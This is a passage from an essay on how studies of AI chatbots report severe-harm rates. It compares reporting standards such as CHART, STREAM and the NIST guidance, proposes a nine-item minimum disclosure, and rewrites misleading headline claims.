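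Authors who follow the checklist state the chatbot's version, the date of the queries, how they determined the sample size, how many people evaluated the answers, and whether those people knew which chatbot they were grading. They also report their evaluation of harmful answers. But none of the 39 subitems mentions confidence intervals, agreement between raters or the selection of a subset for closer grading. Authors could therefore complete the checklist and still present a percentage from 20 hand-picked answers as their main result. A companion paper explains each item in more detail, but authors and editors will probably work from the checklist.

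*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls for much more detail about raters and uncertainty. It sets 28 criteria for how AI developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer that used only part of a test must explain how it chose that part. If people graded the answers, the developer must report the number of graders per answer, a statistic for their agreement and the rule for settling disagreements. It must also state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it set those limits before the test. Version 1 doesn't fully cover red teaming or trials with human participants. It assesses only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by candidly describing a bad test.

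One of the standard's example answers also shows how easily an interval can leave out a major source of uncertainty. It gives an invented score of 47.3% with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten full runs of the same test. A spread of 8.2 points between runs, the figure in a neighbouring example, would produce an interval of about that width. The interval doesn't account for how the score would change with different questions. On a test of 48 questions, the margin from the choice of questions could be about 14 points either way, if the model got each question either always right or always wrong.

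The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines terms for this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, its summary of the February 2026 report AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The narrow interval in the first version of NOHARM suited a claim about benchmark accuracy, but readers who wanted to know about medical AI in general needed the interval for generalized accuracy. NIST leaves the choice to evaluators but wants them to define their measure and disclose their assumptions.

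A separate NIST document, AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's sections on statistical uncertainty, sharing results for individual test items, and qualifying claims. The draft doesn't cover tests that experts grade by hand.

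The same is true of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the EU. It says evaluators should check an automated rater against human judgements on a representative sample, but it excludes expert assessment, red teaming and the interpretation of results from its scope.

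The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Enforcement of those rules begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and not to the AI systems that companies build on them. The Code also doesn't cover an academic study of a chatbot. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, evaluations under the chapter must demonstrate internal validity (sound results for the test itself), external validity (results that carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. External validity would be hard to demonstrate with a hand-picked sample.

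| Guidance | Sampling and raters | Uncertainty | Main gaps for severe-harm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHART | Source of prompts, basis for sample size, number of evaluators, blinding | Statistical methods, in general terms | Selection of a graded subset, rater agreement, intervals |
| STREAM | Number of items, choice of a subset, graders, agreement, rule for disagreements | Interval or similar measure, number of runs | Subjects other than chemistry and biology, red teaming, what the interval covers |
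| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Choice of benchmark, trials per item, results by item | Variation in answers and in test items, qualified claims | Grading by experts |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Whether the result describes fixed questions or a wider set | A suitable interval for each | Selection and agreement of expert raters |
| EU Code, *Safety and Security Chapter* | Internal and external validity, reproducibility | Part of showing validity | Academic studies, and products built on a model |

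Many authors still report no uncertainty. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported the models' performance, Anglin found that fewer than half gave a confidence interval or standard error.

### A proposed minimum statement

The nine items below are a proposal for closing these gaps, not an existing standard, and other people might reasonably choose different ones. Each is included because leaving it out allows a particular error.

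| Item | What authors state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All the outputs or uses that the rate describes | Readers apply a rate for 500 test answers to every patient's question |
| Selection rule and inclusion probabilities | Who or what chose the graded outputs, and each output's chance of selection | Alarming-looking answers stand in for ordinary ones |
| Counts | Severe outputs and graded outputs, before any weighting | "20%" could mean 4 of 20 or 400 of 2,000 |
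| Independent cases | Number of different questions or patient stories, and runs of each | 64 responses to four vignettes pass for 64 emergencies |
| Raters | Number per output, their agreement, and the rule for combining grades | A looser voting rule raises the rate and nobody notices |
| Severity scale | The definition of severe, and whether raters considered likelihood | Possible harm becomes likely or actual harm |
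| Interval | Its limits, confidence level and method, and the errors it covers | An interval for repeated runs passes for one about new patients |
| Extrapolation | The exact sentence that extends the result beyond the graded outputs, with its condition | The condition disappears and the projection becomes a finding |
| Date and version | When the system gave the outputs, and which version it was | Readers blame or credit a current system for an old one's answers |

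All nine items fit into a paragraph. For the hospital that graded 50 flagged and 50 unflagged answers, it could read like this:

> The rate describes 500 answers that version 3.2 of the chatbot gave on 2 March 2026, each to a different patient question. A pharmacist flagged 100 answers as suspicious. Staff then randomly drew 50 of the flagged answers (a 1-in-2 chance of selection) and 50 of the unflagged ones (1 in 8). Three other pharmacists independently graded all 100 sampled answers (Krippendorff's alpha 0.60). An answer counted as severe if at least two of them thought that following it could cause severe harm or death on the WHO scale, however unlikely. Ten of the 50 flagged answers and none of the 50 unflagged ones counted as severe. After weighting, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% upper bound of 11% from exact limits for each group. The bound accounts for the random choice of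 answers but not for grading errors. The result doesn't extend to other questions or later versions.

The 11% comes from adding two upper limits, each at 97.5% confidence. The flagged group could contain up to 29 severe answers and the unflagged group up to 26, which makes 55 out of 500. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the sum has at most a 5% chance of being too low. The method is cautious, but anyone can check it with the counts in the paragraph.

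Authors who don't know the inclusion probabilities can still answer that item fully by saying how the answers were chosen, for example, "Three researchers picked the answers that looked worst." Readers then know that the percentage applies only to the picked answers. Being honest about this requires no more grading.

The raters' false-alarm rate is missing from the list, although it can distort a low rate more than anything else. To measure it well, the hospital would need thousands of answers known to be harmless, which is too much for a minimum requirement. Authors who have an estimate should publish it, and those who don't should at least state, as the hospital does, that the interval does not account for grading errors.

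Developers may object that details of dangerous tests could help people who want to build weapons. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such details if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in the published report. That seems reasonable for test questions and model answers, but it would rarely justify hiding the number of graded items or the rule for choosing them.

Journals could adopt the missing items without a new guideline, because the CHART Collaborative planned to review its checklist regularly and change it if at least 90% of a standing 14-member panel agree. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), offers another route for developers. Its basic template for documenting a model makes the whole evaluation section optional, but any interested group can write a "profile" that makes the section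 compulsory and adds fields. A group of hospitals could write a profile for medical chatbots and ask for documentation that follows it when they buy.

### Rules for the headline sentence

Most readers will see only one sentence about the rate, so authors should write that sentence themselves and put it in both the abstract and the press release.

A report should never give a population percentage based on a hand-picked sample. It can still state how many dangerous answers experts found, how the researchers looked for them, and the minimum rate that the confirmed answers establish.

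*A report should give an upper bound when experts found no severe case.* "None of 100 randomly chosen answers was severe, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%" is much more informative than "0%". The bound has to be calculated from the number of independent cases, not the number of responses. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to four textbook emergencies. With four cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed emergencies is 53%, and even that holds only if the four were drawn at random from real emergencies.

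*A report should give the count beside the percentage when experts graded few items.* A sensible cut-off is about 100 independent items, because below that a single item changes the rate by more than one percentage point. "Four of 20 answers (20%)" is hardly longer than "20% of answers" and lets readers judge how rough the figure is.

### Three claims rewritten

| Published claim | Version that follows the rules |
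|---|---|
| "22% Harm Rate with Copilot Use" | Experts reviewed 20 Copilot answers about medicines, picked from 500 because they looked wrong or risky, and warned that some could seriously harm or kill a patient who followed them. The study doesn't show how often Copilot gives such answers. |
| "ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies" | In a test with two emergencies, ChatGPT Health failed to send a patient with severe asthma to the emergency department in 28 of 32 responses, but it recognised a dangerous complication of diabetes in 27 of 32. Two illnesses are too few to show how often it misses emergencies in general. |
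| Anthropic projects nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities | Reviewers confirmed 1,094 severe software flaws among 1,752 reports from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The company projects nearly 3,900 in total if its other 4,450 reports hold up equally well, but the reviewed reports were not a random sample. |

The Copilot version uses the vague word "some" instead of a percentage because the published figures don't support a firm count. Each answer could receive at most seven ratings of severe harm or death, one from each expert, so the 31 such ratings must have covered at least five answers. But there may be no answer that most of the experts rated that way.

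The ChatGPT Health version drops the 52% because that figure averages two very different results. The counts are also more useful to patients, because someone with asthma learns from them that the chatbot handled an attack badly, which "over 50% of emergencies" doesn't convey. Whether a case counts as an emergency still depends on the researchers' answer key, and a clinician in the follow-up study doubted that classification for one of the asthma vignettes. A longer article should mention this.

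The sentence about Mythos gives the confirmed number first, then the projection along with the condition it depends on. Anthropic had published all of these numbers itself, so a reporter could have written the sentence in May without any calculation.

Headline writers have room for perhaps ten words, which is enough to be both accurate and interesting. Examples include "Some Copilot drug advice could seriously harm patients, experts warn", "ChatGPT Health mishandled asthma emergency in 28 of 32 tests" and "Reviewers confirm 1,094 severe software flaws found by Claude".

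### Objections

#### One severe failure may matter whatever its rate

A chatbot that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose has a serious fault, whether it does so once in 20 answers or once in 20,000. The Princeton University researchers say that a few catastrophic failures by AI agents can be worse than many harmless ones, so they want NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a model's maximum score on a weapons-related test may deserve extra weight because a single dangerous output could do great damage.

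This objection holds when one failure is enough to settle the question, such as whether to fix a fault or whether a model is capable of something dangerous. Authors can then leave out the rate and describe the failure. The items about raters and severity matter more here, because the claim depends on experts being right about one answer, and judging a single case takes many more reviews per case than estimating an overall rate does.

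A hospital choosing between two chatbots that have each given a dangerous answer needs to know how often each one does so, not just the worst answer each has given. The worst case found also depends on how long people looked, so more thorough testing will tend to make the same chatbot look worse unless the report gives the number of attempts.

#### Wide intervals can be used to dismiss real harm

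If experts find 4 severe answers in a random sample of 20, the developer can reply that the true rate might be only 6%. It is reasonable to be suspicious of such replies. McCaslin and colleagues note that tobacco companies promoted flawed research for decades, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before it was withdrawn.

But the same interval extends to 44%, and 6% is still one answer in 17. A fair rule would require a critic who calls a chatbot dangerous to defend that claim using the lower limit, and a developer who calls it safe to use the upper limit. Under this rule, a wide interval weakens the developer's case at least as much as the critic's.

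The objection is more serious when the lower limit is close to zero. With 1 severe answer in 20, the interval runs from 0.1% to 25%, and a developer could truthfully call the result "consistent with a very low rate". The report should then open with the answer that experts confirmed as severe and explain what was wrong with it, because that answer is harmful whatever the true rate is. Leaving out the interval would not help much, because the developer can calculate it from the counts.

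#### Intervals lend false precision to biased samples

When a sample is hand-picked, it is best to publish no interval, because readers can easily mistake it for a margin of error for the chatbot as a whole. The Copilot study's interval of 10% to 40% was easy to misread this way.

Many samples are only partly biased, and authors can then report identification bounds as well. Suppose the hospital draws 100 answers at random, but its experts run out of time and skip the 10 longest. They find 9 severe answers among the other 90, a rate of 10%. The rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the skipped answers are severe, to 19%, if all of them are. The Wilson interval from the 90 graded answers is 5% to 18%, which excludes the highest possible rate in the full sample. A reader who sees both ranges can tell that the skipped answers matter.

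The objection doesn't justify publishing a percentage without a range. A bare "10%" has the same bias as either of these and looks more precise.

#### Experts' time is better spent finding failures than counting them

Grading only flagged answers is mostly right while developers are still changing a system. Suppose the hospital can have 200 answers graded and one flagged answer in five is severe. Grading only flagged answers would uncover about 40 severe ones. If the staff used 60 of the grades on a random sample of unflagged answers, they would find about 28 severe flagged answers instead. If none of the 60 unflagged answers were severe, the staff could conclude only that the severe-harm rate among unflagged answers is probably below 5%. Such a weak bound does not justify missing about 12 severe failures if the developer will fix the failures next week and make the rate obsolete.

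A severe-harm rate becomes more useful than a list of failures when someone wants to compare two products, apply a release threshold or tell the public how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A list can't show that the rate is low, and its length depends on how hard people searched.

The minimum statement takes little expert time because most of it describes work the researchers have already done. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their longer standard and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. Researchers who prefer to spend all their experts' time finding failures can publish the failures and the number of answers searched, without a percentage.
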